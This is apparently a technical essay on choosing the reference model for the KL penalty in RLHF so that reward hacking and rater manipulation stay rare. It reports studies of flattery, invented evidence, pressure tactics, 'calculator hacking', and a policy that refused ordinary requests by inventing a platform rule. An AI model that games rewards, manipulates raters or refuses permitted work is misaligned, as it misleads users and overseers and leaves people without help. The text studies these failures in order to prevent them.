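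If a program that describes the trusted people takes 1,000 bits and initial weights depend on program length, meeting that condition requires α to be below 2^−1000. With α that small, a great many candidates count as plausible, and the more there are, the more often at least one of them assigns a low probability to a good response.

Cohen and colleagues offer the reassurance that the cubes of the probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over all time, so the need for help fades, though possibly slowly. For example, a probability of t^(−0.34) at step t would meet this condition but still be nearly 1% after a million steps, by which time the imitator would have asked about 14,000 times. For a chatbot with millions of users, somebody would have to answer those requests or the model would have to decline.

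The guarantee also depends on the demonstrators, because pessimism removes imitation errors but not their own habits. If they shade the truth once in a thousand responses, then under the theorem a policy that always does so has a KL divergence of at least 6.9 nats, which is a penalty of at least 0.69 points at β = 0.1. The proposal therefore needs demonstrators who never manipulate anyone, even without noticing.

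The paper offers no tractable version of the imitator and calls approximating it an open question. Cohen and colleagues suggest that taking the minimum over an ensemble of models may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. An ensemble of language models would also lack the exact zeros, and models trained on similar text are likely to share faults. If all five models in an ensemble invent a citation in 4% of their answers, in the same ways, taking the minimum leaves the rate at 4%.

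## Failures that no choice of reference repairs

Even a perfectly curated reference protects users only if the calculated KL penalty holds in real training. The calculation assumes that rewards stay within a moderate range, that training on one prompt doesn't affect the others, that β is large enough to matter, and that the code applies the penalty correctly. When one of these assumptions fails, a better reference may help very little.

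### Rewards with heavy tails

In the examples so far, a manipulative response has gained a point or so of reward. If a few responses instead have absurdly high scores, the policy can raise its average reward by producing them only occasionally, which adds little KL divergence.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. They prove that if the proxy rewards of the reference's responses are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−ax) for every a > 0.

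The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t, and let F(t) be the reference's probability of a reward above t. Raise that probability to c/t, keeping the reference's proportions on each side of the threshold. A fraction c/t of responses now earns more than t, so the average reward rises by roughly c or more. The divergence is at most about

(c/t) × log( 1/F(t) ).

With a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold t rises, while the gain remains at least c.

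For example, suppose the reference policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Raising the probability of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds 1.5 to the average reward, with a divergence of only 0.013 nats. For rewards above a million, the same gain requires about 0.00003 nats. If the rewards followed a standard normal distribution, rewards above 1,000 would be so improbable that raising their probability to one in a thousand would take about 500 nats.

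Curation hardly changes this. A filter that made every reward above 1,000 a million times rarer would raise the divergence in the example from 0.013 to 0.027 nats, and the policy could lower it again by targeting a higher threshold. The formula for the optimal policy also fails when rewards are heavy-tailed. It divides by the average of exp(r/β) under the reference, which is then infinite at every β, so there is no optimal policy to calculate.

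The policy can earn the high score without improving. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy very close to the reference can be only slightly better than it, so almost all of the extra reward is error. Kwa and colleagues find the same problem when, instead of penalizing KL, they keep only responses that score above a threshold. Under slightly stronger assumptions, the average quality of those responses falls back to the reference's as the threshold rises.

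They don't claim that training will find these policies. They expect reward and divergence to grow together in most runs, which leaves room for real improvement. They also show that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

To see which case applies in practice, they scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model. The small model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

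Random samples give little information about the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched automatically for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored about 2.6 points above the Llama model's average, but its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model, for an average gain of 0.026 points. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty would be about fifty times the gain, so it would work as intended here.

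The search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and both reward models are small by current standards. The measurements suggest that heavy tails weren't a practical problem for these two models, but don't show whether they would be for larger ones. Developers can also remove the theoretical problem by bounding the reward, for example with a rating from 1 to 10. Bounding has a disadvantage where the true stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses if its reward were clipped.

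For rater manipulation, their assumption of independence is the more worrying one. Raters' errors depend on quality because some answers are harder to judge than others. In an example adapted from theirs, true quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Raters judge very good and very bad answers perfectly, but on answers within 1 point of the average they make random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality. However high a developer sets the required score, the average quality of the answers that pass never gets much beyond 1, because nearly all the very high scores go to ordinary answers that raters misjudged. Light tails don't prevent this, and neither does a reference that produces the same mixture of good and ordinary answers.

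### Errors too rare to find in ordinary samples

A judge may also overrate a few rare responses by a moderate amount. A developer who checks the judge on ordinary samples from the starting model will hardly ever see those responses, but training can still make them common.

In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) propose a different way to choose responses for expert review. They define a response's envelope as the highest probability it could have after training on any reward reasonably close to the judge's. They sample responses in proportion to their envelopes and use the experts' labels to correct the judge before the final training run.

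They analyse a simple case in which each label corrects the judge on only one response. Suppose 1,000 equally likely bad responses have a combined probability of 0.1% under the starting model. By their formulas, even 1.8 million labels on ordinary samples would, with 95% probability, leave at least a dozen of the bad responses uncorrected. About 20,000 labels on envelope samples would correct all 1,000 with the same probability, provided the final training is strong enough to expose the judge's errors. A real correction would generalise to similar responses, so the actual difference should be smaller.

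Correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking in experiments on clinical notes and a controlled sycophancy task, while ordinary samples left it in place. The method assumes that the judge is already close to the truth, which developers usually can't verify. It also needs experts who can recognise the manipulation. Where such experts exist, correcting the judge is a more direct remedy than changing the reference, because it removes the approval gain.

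### One prompt's training changes another's answers

The formula for the ideal policy treats each prompt as a separate problem, but a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. An update that makes a response more likely on one prompt can therefore make it more likely on others. Li and colleagues, whose account of training as a filter appeared earlier, tested how this affects wrong answers that are rewarded.

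A two-layer transformer with about 100,000 parameters multiplied single digits from 2 to 9, a task small enough to calculate every probability exactly. There were 64 problems and 100 possible answers, the two-digit strings from 00 to 99. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong string. In one version, each problem had its own wrong string. In another, all 64 problems shared the same one. Both versions accepted the same number of errors.

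Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of the answers that earned reward were wrong, averaged over problems. After training without a KL penalty, that share was 2.5% when each problem had its own error and 16.0% when all problems shared the same error. True accuracy ended at 97.4% with separate errors and 84.0% with a shared one. Training that acted as an ideal filter would have left the share of wrong answers at 12.8% in both versions.

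Shared weights explain the difference. Whenever a problem accepts the wrong string, training pushes that string up, and whenever a problem rejects it, training pushes it down. If the string is equally likely on every problem and the problems influence one another equally, the main effect is proportional to

(share of problems that accept the string) − (share of all answers that earn reward).

A string that earns reward on 75% of problems therefore becomes more likely while half of the model's answers earn reward, and less likely once 90% do. Li and colleagues caution that this covers only one part of the interaction, and that the omitted parts are about as large.

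The increase to 16.0% is weak evidence of amplification on its own, because the ten runs ended anywhere from 2% to 56% and their median, 11%, was below the starting value. Amplification was much clearer with other training settings. The table shows how far the share of rewarded answers that were wrong moved from its starting value.

| Training method | Each problem has its own error | All problems share one error |
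|---|---|---|
| Adam, selected learning rate | −0.104 | +0.028 |
| Adam, three times that rate | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| GRPO with sampled answers | −0.103 | +0.663 |
| Plain gradient descent | −0.077 | +0.867 |

When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the effect of how widely problems shared an error almost disappeared. With the universal error, the wrong share fell by 0.090 and accuracy stayed at 95.9%. This is strong evidence that shared weights cause the effect in this task.

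A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference's mixture, which isn't always an improvement. When each problem had its own error, raising β to 0.3 returned the wrong share to its starting value and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty preserved errors that training had been removing. By the same logic, a strong penalty should restrain an error that all problems share, but it would again reduce accuracy somewhat. In both cases, the reference matters only when the penalty is strong enough to override the effects of shared weights.

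Flattery resembles the universal error, since raters reward it on almost any topic. An invented statistic about one drug resembles an error accepted on only one problem. If the toy result carried over, training would make flattery more common than the formula predicts and the invented statistic less common. In that case, developers should first correct the mistakes that raters make across many prompts. In the toy task, Li and colleagues found that fixing the universal error gave 8 points more accuracy than fixing an equal number of scattered errors when both were tested at the selected learning rate, and 38 points more at three times that rate.

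That comparison calls for caution. The shared error was the same two-digit string every time, whereas flattery is worded differently on every prompt. The researchers had also put the errors into the model's supervised training, so the model didn't discover them itself. Li and colleagues have not tested their account on full-sized language models, and it is limited by Williams and colleagues' experiment with simulated users, in which the model learned to target the few users who rewarded manipulation. When the prompt clearly identifies such users, a network can apparently learn to treat them differently despite using the same weights. The direction of the toy result is plausible for rater manipulation, but we can't use its size to estimate the effect in commercial models.

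### Penalties too weak to matter

The KL penalty can be correct in principle and still make no visible difference. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a gold reward model and smaller proxies. The gold score eventually fell as the policies moved away from the starting model, and the KL penalty brought no measurable gain in that score.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same with newer models. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores and used these as judges in training. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before scoring, and others scored directly.

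The KL experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored directly, with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Every setting led to similar reward hacking, in which the training judge's scores rose while the gold judge's scores fell.

The formula gives a possible explanation. GRPO, the algorithm they used, divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that a group contains only two scores, and that a share q of responses has the higher one. After this rescaling, the gap between the two is

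1 / √( q(1−q) ),

which is never less than 2, however small the original gap was. At β = 0.1, a correctly computed penalty would then keep a rewarded behaviour in the minority only if its reference probability were below about one in 500 million. At smaller values of β, it would have to be far rarer still. Real scores also vary for other reasons, which narrows the gap. Even so, much of the sweep probably lay where replacing the reference would have made no difference.

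The penalty can help. Ackermann and colleagues found that a fixed penalty beat no penalty for their 3-billion-parameter model on general instructions. Some of their runs used a β of 0.3, three times the highest value in the reasoning-judge study. The two projects also used different judges, models and lengths of training, so β may not explain the whole difference. Without a sweep that raises β until the penalty also prevents useful learning, we can't conclude from the reasoning-judge study that the KL penalty fails at every strength.

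In the reasoning-judge study, the gold judge gave very high ratings to policies trained against reasoning judges without a KL penalty. Liu and colleagues read one such policy's responses and found that it refused ordinary requests, invented a rule that forbade them, and then added a note praising its own refusal. When asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, it claimed that the platform prohibited writing essays. The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

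These policies improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly, which suggests that the strategy was rare at first. An instruction-tuned reference should make such a strategy very improbable, so this is the kind of failure a strong KL penalty is most likely to prevent. The published sweep didn't test this case because it used only the judge that scored directly. Gold scores couldn't have shown whether the penalty worked, because the gold judge also overrated responses that used the strategy, and rewriting the judge's instructions to warn about it did not help.

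### Code that penalises something else

Developers estimate the KL divergence from samples, and an estimate can have the right average value and still give training the wrong gradient. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, work out what the common versions do. (They are a different team from the one behind the reasoning-judge study.)

The simplest estimate for a sampled response is

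k1 = log( policy probability / reference probability ).

The average of k1 over the policy's samples is exactly the KL divergence. PPO implementations usually subtract β × k1 from the reward, which gives the correct gradient. If a developer instead adds k1 to the loss and differentiates it, the reference drops out of the gradient because its log-probability doesn't depend on the policy's weights. The rest of the gradient averages to zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to 1, so the term adds noise but no penalty. When Liu and colleagues trained a small mathematics model this way with β = 0.5, the results were nearly indistinguishable from training with no KL term.

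GRPO usually puts another estimate in the loss:

k3 = reference/policy − 1 + log( policy/reference ).

The KL estimator in GRPO has the correct average value, but differentiating it replaces the proper strength of the penalty on a response, log(policy/reference), with 1 − reference/policy. If flattery has a probability of 0.1% under the reference and 50% under the policy, the proper strength is log 500, or about 6.2. GRPO's estimator gives 0.998, and its value never exceeds 1 however far the policy moves.

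Averaged over the policy's own samples, the gradient of GRPO's k3 penalty equals the gradient of the forward KL, KL(reference || policy), which hardly restrains new behaviour. The table shows how much this can affect the share of flattering responses after ideal training, with an approval gain of 1 and β = 0.2.

| Reference probability of flattery | Intended KL penalty | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
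| 0.01 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.001 | 13% | 80% |
| 0.000001 | 0.015% | 80% |

A reference with less flattery prevents flattery under the intended penalty, but with k3 in the loss, making flattery ten thousand times rarer in the reference has almost no effect on the ideal result. In practice, training might never sample such a rare behaviour. The example treats each response as a single choice, whereas GRPO applies the estimate token by token, so the figures fit best where one word decides between flattery and frankness.

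The difference was milder in experiments. Liu and colleagues compared k3 with half the square of k1, which gives the correct gradient when a developer puts it in the loss, on mathematics problems with β = 0.5. Both restrained the policy, but the squared version kept it closer to the reference and made training steadier. The rewards came from correct answers, so the comparison doesn't measure how much extra flattery k3 would permit.

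Reusing old samples causes another error. Developers often generate a batch of responses and then update the policy several times before generating more. Suppose 10% of the batch is flattering, and after a few updates the current policy flatters 20% of the time. Flattering responses should now count double in the KL term, and the others slightly less. Liu and colleagues point out that implementations that put the KL estimate in the loss commonly omit this correction. PPO's usual method largely avoids the problem because the penalty is part of the reward, which PPO already reweights. But *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) finds that with old samples, none of the configurations it discusses has an unbiased gradient for the divergence of whole responses.

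These faults are much easier to fix than a poorly chosen reference. A developer can either subtract k1 from the reward or add half its square to the loss, and can either generate fresh samples for each update or reweight the old ones. But a developer who compares two references without checking the code may conclude that the choice doesn't matter when the penalty never took effect.

### Direct preference optimisation sees only its pairs

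Direct preference optimisation has no separate KL term that could go wrong in this way, but it has a gap of its own. For each pair of responses, it lowers the loss

−log σ( β × [ log( π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred) ) − log( π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected) ) ] ).

The loss uses the reference policy only through its probabilities for the two responses in each pair. The method is guaranteed to have the same ideal solution as RLHF only if the comparisons connect all the responses that the policy could give. A real dataset contains a few responses per prompt, and the loss doesn't directly restrict the other responses.

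Suppose every comparison in a dataset pairs a frank response with a vague one, so no manipulative response appears. For simplicity, treat each of the three kinds as a single response.

| | Frank | Vague | Manipulative | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0 |
| Policy A | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.38 nats |
| Policy B | 50% | 5% | 45% | 1.60 nats |

Both policies make the frank response ten times as likely as the vague one, so they have exactly the same direct preference optimisation loss, whereas an explicit KL penalty would penalise policy A less. Lowering the reference's probability of manipulation from 1% to one in a million would leave the loss practically unchanged, since the manipulative response never appears in it.

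This loss doesn't reward moving to policy B either. Which policy training reaches depends on how updates to the frank and vague responses change the probability of other text through the shared weights. Both responses in a pair tend to become less likely during training, which shows that probability can move to text outside the dataset, though that text isn't necessarily manipulative.

The gap is easier to close than the problems caused by heavy-tailed rewards or shared weights are to fix. A developer can sample new responses from the policy during training and add them to the comparisons, or add an explicit KL penalty calculated on such samples. New comparisons bring the manipulative responses into the loss, where the reference can affect them, but raters must still recognise those responses as worse.

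## Testing and choosing a reference

A developer can measure most of what decides between references before training starts. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the manipulative behaviours of concern and write a test for each.
2. Estimate the probability p of each behaviour under every candidate reference.
3. Measure each behaviour's approval gain Δ, with the reward model and with raters.
4. Compare Δ/β with log(1/p), and rank the behaviours.
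5. During training, log the KL divergence from a frozen copy of the original reference as well as from the active one, and track how often each behaviour occurs.

### Writing the tests and choosing the prompts

A useful test gives a yes or no for each response. To test for flattery, a developer can write business plans that each contain a deliberate flaw, then count the responses that praise the plan without mentioning the flaw. To test for invented evidence, the developer can look up each cited source. Where no such check exists, a language model can grade the responses, but the developer should first compare its grades with those of careful people.

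The list should also include a few good behaviours, such as admitting ignorance. Otherwise a narrow reference may look safe only because it makes the KL penalty large for all unusual behaviour.

The choice of prompts matters too, because the KL penalty depends on p for each prompt. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes test prompts from real use. OpenAI cuts off users' conversations with an earlier model after a user's message and has a new model write the next reply. Graders with fixed instructions then look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including deceiving the user about tool use. Across three releases of GPT-5 models, the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale.

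The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the actual rate was 35.2, mainly because the test environment didn't fully reproduce the real one. This 21-fold error changes log(1/p) by 3 nats. Developers without user logs can take prompts from public collections such as WildChat, which gave weaker but still informative predictions. To test a reference, a developer would put it in the new model's place and use the exact format planned for training.

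### Estimating rare behaviours

Ordinary sampling is enough to estimate p, the frequency of a behaviour under the reference policy, when the behaviour is common. If it occurs once in a thousand responses, 10,000 samples will contain about 10 cases, give or take 3. A 30% error in p changes the KL divergence by only about 0.3 nats. Precision matters more for behaviours that raters can't detect, because their frequency after fine-tuning is roughly proportional to p.

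For rarer behaviours, a developer can use importance sampling, which Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, adapt to language models. They sample from an altered version of the model that misbehaves often, then correct for the alteration. Each response that shows the behaviour counts as

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model,

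and every other response counts as zero. The average of these values estimates p. For example, if half of the altered model's responses show the behaviour and their ratios average 1 in 5,000, the estimate of p is 1 in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues alter the model by computing the difference between its average internal activations on examples with and without the trait, then adding a multiple of that difference to its activations as it generates text. On harmful requests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. They also tested it on sycophancy and hallucination, with 20 leading questions for each, and it was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. The method requires access to the model's weights, which a developer normally has for a reference. Any errors by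 the judge carry over into the estimate.

Their results also show that testing only one wording of a request can be misleading. They had another model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of 25 rewordings. The KL divergence needed to make the harmful answer certain therefore fell from 13.9 nats to 1.7. A developer should test several wordings of every prompt and record the lowest divergence needed as well as the average.

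A test set of a few hundred prompts will still miss the worst prompts among millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad those will be by extrapolation. They measure the behaviour's probability on each test prompt, take the ten highest values and fit a line to

−log( log(1/p) )

against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Since log(1/p) is the KL cost of making the behaviour certain, the line means that the lowest cost among n prompts falls as a power of n. Suppose the lowest cost is 9 nats among 100 prompts and 6 among 1,000. Each tenfold increase then multiplies it by two-thirds, so among 100,000 prompts we would expect a cost of about 2.7 nats, or a probability of 7%.

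When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten (2.3 nats) of the true value. The method assumes that the later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and it is sensitive to which ten prompts happen to score highest. Jones and colleagues tested it on dangerous chemistry and power-seeking, among other behaviours, but not on manipulating raters.

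Other methods search for rare prompts instead of rare responses. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) express a small probability as a product of larger ones. If a tenth of prompts produce a response above one severity level, and a tenth of those exceed a higher level, then one prompt in a hundred exceeds the higher level. By repeatedly varying the worst prompts found so far, their method can estimate a small probability with as few as 200 evaluations. It needs no access to the weights, but they tested it only on overlong and repetitive output, and they caution that their artificial prompts don't give real-world rates. It also uses only the response the model produces by choosing the most probable token at each step, so it can help find dangerous prompts but doesn't measure the p in the KL formula, which is the probability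 that random sampling produces the behaviour on a given prompt.

An estimate of exactly zero is the most dangerous error here, because it makes the KL divergence needed for manipulation look infinite. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that methods that search for prompts that trigger an output will probably return zero if they find none. It proposes fitting a distribution to the model's activations and extrapolating. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested such methods on probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found that one extrapolation method tends to overestimate, and they argue that the choice of method should depend on which error is worse. For choosing a reference, overestimating p is the safer error because it makes manipulation appear to need less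 KL divergence than it does. Their experiments used very small models and single-token outputs, so developers can't yet rely on these methods for whole responses. If n ordinary samples contain no cases, the developer should use 3/n, the upper limit from the earlier rule for demonstrations, instead of zero.

### Measuring the approval gain

Training optimises the reward model's scores, so the developer should measure Δ in those scores first. This requires pairs of responses to the same prompt, one showing the behaviour and one honest, ideally sampled from the candidate references or their altered versions. The difference in average score works if the scores don't vary much. If they do, a better measure is β times the logarithm of the ratio that Shapira and colleagues derive from the averages of exp(r/β).

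Raters should then judge the same pairs. If they choose the manipulative response with frequency s, the gain Δ on the reward model's scale is log(s/(1−s)). With 400 comparisons and s near one half, the typical error in Δ is about 0.1. That error amounts to 1 nat at β = 0.1 and 5 nats at β = 0.02, so with a weak penalty it may matter more than a tenfold error in p.

Some of the prompts should have answers that the developer knows and the raters don't, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The developer can then see whether the behaviour makes raters accept more wrong answers. If the reward model gives the behaviour higher scores but the raters don't prefer it, the error is in the reward model, and new comparisons that include the behaviour should help. If the raters prefer it too, they need more time, better tools or a way to check outcomes.

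### Ranking the behaviours

The developer calculates the margin Δ/β − log(1/p) for each behaviour under each reference and ranks the behaviours by margin. Under ideal training, a rare behaviour with a positive margin becomes more common than honest responses. If the developer plans to reset the reference, the calculation should use β divided by the number of rounds.

Lowering β increases the margin most for behaviours with a large gain. The most likely problems are therefore habits the reference already has when the penalty is strong, and the behaviours raters like best when it is weak, even if the reference rarely produces them.

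### Best-of-n sampling as a cheap probe

A developer can also test a reference and a reward model together without training anything. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n responses to a prompt from the reference, scores them and keeps the best one. This procedure defines a new policy, whose KL divergence from the reference is at most

log n − (n−1)/n,

or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. If the winning responses are usually manipulative, there is a manipulative policy within 5.9 nats of the reference, and at β = 0.1 its penalty is at most 0.59 points.

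The expression comes from ranking the reference's responses by reward. Let u be the share of the reference's probability on responses that score no higher than a given one. For a single sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, u has density n × u^(n−1), so the divergence is the average of log( n × u^(n−1) ), which equals log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n. Because real responses are discrete, the actual divergence can be lower than this but not higher.

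Stiennon and colleagues, among others, used the formula as if it were exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is an upper bound for every n and every prompt. The proof requires a finite number of possible responses, which a length limit ensures, and no two responses with the same reward, which a fixed rule for breaking ties takes care of.

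The bound can be very loose. If a model has only two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is nearly exact when each response is so improbable that n samples rarely include duplicates, as with most long answers. The warning still holds when the bound is loose, because the manipulative policy is then even closer to the reference.

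The rarer the behaviour, the more samples you need to draw. Huang and colleagues note that best-of-n misses the highest-scoring kind of response with probability at most C/n, where C is the average number of samples needed to see one. If those responses are manipulative and C is 50, best-of-n with 1,000 samples will miss them on at most 5% of prompts.

Finding no problem with best-of-n is weaker evidence than finding one. Best-of-n can't make any behaviour more than n times as likely, so with n = 1,000 it selects a one-in-a-million trick at most 0.1% of the time. Another policy with the same KL divergence from the reference, 5.9 nats, could use the trick in nearly half of its responses, and training will favour that policy if the trick's reward gain is large enough. With a gain of Δ = 1 and a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, training multiplies the trick's odds by 22,000, far more than best-of-n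 can with 1,000 samples.

The probe can also exaggerate a problem, because its result depends only on which response scores highest, not by how much. Suppose flattering responses have a total probability of 1% under the reference and always score 0.05 above all others. Best-of-1,000 would select one almost every time, but ideal training at β = 0.1 would raise their probability only to 1.6%. The developer should therefore record how far the winning responses lead as well as how they behave.

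### A worked case

Suppose a developer is training a model to give personal finance advice and has three candidate references: a pretrained model, an SFT model and a curated model trained on filtered web text. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The developer lists three behaviours. Flattery is praising a savings plan without mentioning its planted flaw. An invented figure is a number that isn't in the named source. Pressure is using a fear the user has mentioned to push a decision the facts don't support.

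The developer then collects 10,000 responses from each reference, counting only those that answer the question. This is enough to estimate how often flattery and invented figures occur. Pressure appears about ten times in the pretrained model's responses, twice in the curated model's and never in the SFT model's, so the developer uses importance sampling to estimate its frequency. Raters choose flattery over an honest answer 55% of the time and pressure over an honest answer 73% of the time. They can't detect the invented figures. The reward model agrees with the raters on all three behaviors.

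| Behaviour | Pretrained | SFT | Curated | Approval gain Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 5% | 25% | 1% | 0.2 |
| Invented figure | 4% | 8% | 0.5% | 0 |
| Pressure | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 1 |

The people who wrote the SFT demonstrations were generous with praise but never pressured anyone. The curators removed most of the flattery but, like the raters, mistook much of the skilful pressure for good advice.

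With the curated reference and β = 0.5, flattery has the highest margin (−4.2) and pressure the lowest (−6.5). At β = 0.1, pressure has the highest margin (+1.5), and flattery's is −2.6. The margin for invented figures is −5.3 for every β.

The ranking of the references also changes. The next table gives the share of responses that show any of the three behaviours after ideal training, assuming each response shows at most one.

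| β | Pretrained | SFT | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 53% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 74% | 82% |

The SFT reference is the worst of the three at β = 0.5 and 0.2 but the best at β = 0.1. The kind of manipulation matters too. At β = 0.1, the policy trained with the SFT reference mostly flatters and uses pressure in under 1% of responses, while the other two use pressure in more than 80%.

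If the model learns enough at β = 0.2, the developer should choose the curated reference. If useful learning requires β = 0.1, none of the references is acceptable, and the developer should improve the ratings first. If better-informed raters halved the gain from pressure, a model trained with the curated reference at β = 0.1 would give misleading responses 10% of the time instead of 82%.

If the developer trains with the curated reference at β = 0.2, the calculation predicts that 2.8% of responses will use pressure and 2.6% will use flattery. This change in the mix of responses adds only 0.12 nats to the KL divergence. Ordinary changes in style could easily hide an increase that small, so the developer has to track each behaviour's frequency directly. If the developer then resets the reference to the trained model and trains again at the same β, ideal training gives the same result as training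 once from the original reference at β = 0.1, with 82% of responses misleading. The change in the mix would then add 2.4 nats to the divergence from the new reference and 6.4 nats to the divergence from the frozen original.

### What to log during training

Logging the divergence from the frozen original as well requires keeping one more model in memory and running it once over each sampled text. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu and colleagues warn that the k3 estimate can be severely biased or have infinite variance when two models differ widely. The policy may be far from the original after several resets, so the plain log ratio, k1, is the safer estimate to record.

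If the developer also samples from the frozen original, they can estimate KL(original || policy), which rises when the policy becomes much less likely to give responses the original often gave. Lambert describes a study in which this quantity, measured on the new task's prompts, closely tracked how much models had forgotten of earlier tasks (R² = 0.96). A developer could also use it to detect that a model is becoming less likely to admit when it doesn't know something.

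### Signs of a wrong choice

The clearest sign is that approval rises while correctness doesn't. To detect this, at several points in training the developer should have fresh raters judge the policy's answers to a fixed set of questions with known answers. The most informative figure is how often the raters approve wrong answers. If this rate rises, the policy is getting better at persuading people of falsehoods, and the developer should stop training and repeat the measurements of Δ and p. The cause may be the ratings or the penalty's code rather than the reference.

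After resets, a low recorded KL divergence alongside a large rise in reward should also cause concern. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the gain in average reward is at most proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, if the rewards under the reference have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, the limit is

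σ × √( 2 × KL ).

A gain of three standard deviations therefore requires at least 4.5 nats. If the logged KL is only 0.5 nats, it was probably measured from a recent copy of the policy, although heavy-tailed rewards or faulty code could also explain the mismatch.

A third sign is a behaviour concentrated on a few prompts. In the finance case, pressure might appear in 2.8% of responses, exactly as predicted, but all of those responses might come from the 5% of conversations in which the user mentions debt. The policy would then use pressure 56% of the time in those conversations, while a developer who checked only the overall rate might conclude that the penalty is working. Developers should therefore break down each frequency by topic and by what the prompt reveals about the user, and read the responses that diverge most from the original.

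### Behaviours that nobody listed

The procedure can't measure a behaviour that nobody has thought of. An unlisted trick has no p or Δ in the tables, and it could become common while every tracked frequency stays low.

Reading the winners of best-of-n sampling helps somewhat, since it requires no list. In their OpenAI study, Williams and colleagues also ran an automated audit that searches simulated conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They show that it would have found "calculator hacking", a new form of reward hacking in GPT-5.1, before release. Their detection threshold was about 0.003% of traffic. If a behaviour is just below that frequency in the reference, moving the policy entirely to it takes a KL divergence of 10.4 nats, so at β = 0.1 an approval gain of slightly more than 1 would make it the majority response. The developer should therefore audit the policy during training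 as well as the reference, although a trick that fools raters may also fool the auditor.

### The four references compared

The table shows what to expect of each reference before measuring it. Behaviours labelled "cheap" have a small KL penalty under that reference, and those labelled "dear" have a large one.

| Reference | Cheap | Dear | Main failure | Reasonable choice when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
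| Pretrained model | Flattery, sales talk and other familiar persuasion; not answering the question | Gibberish; sometimes answering at all | Getting useful answers may require a β too low to restrain flattery | The model already answers reliably in the training format, and the available demonstrations are worse than web text |
| SFT model | The demonstrators' habits, such as sounding certain, agreeing or inventing quotations | The wrong format, crude manipulation, and good responses missing from the demonstrations | Training amplifies the habits that raters like | The demonstrations are broad and honest, and the measured rates of manipulation are low; this is the usual default |
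| Periodically updated | Anything that earlier rounds made common | Large changes within one round | Total drift has no limit, while the recorded KL stays low | A program checks the reward, or good behaviour is too rare in the original and the developer trusts the raters; log a frozen original either way |
| Curated reference | Manipulation that the curators missed | Manipulation that they removed, and sometimes honest warnings about it | Even a 99% filter adds only 4.6 nats, and curators may share the raters' blind spots | Manipulation comes from recognisable sources or fails a check, and β is high enough for the added cost to matter |
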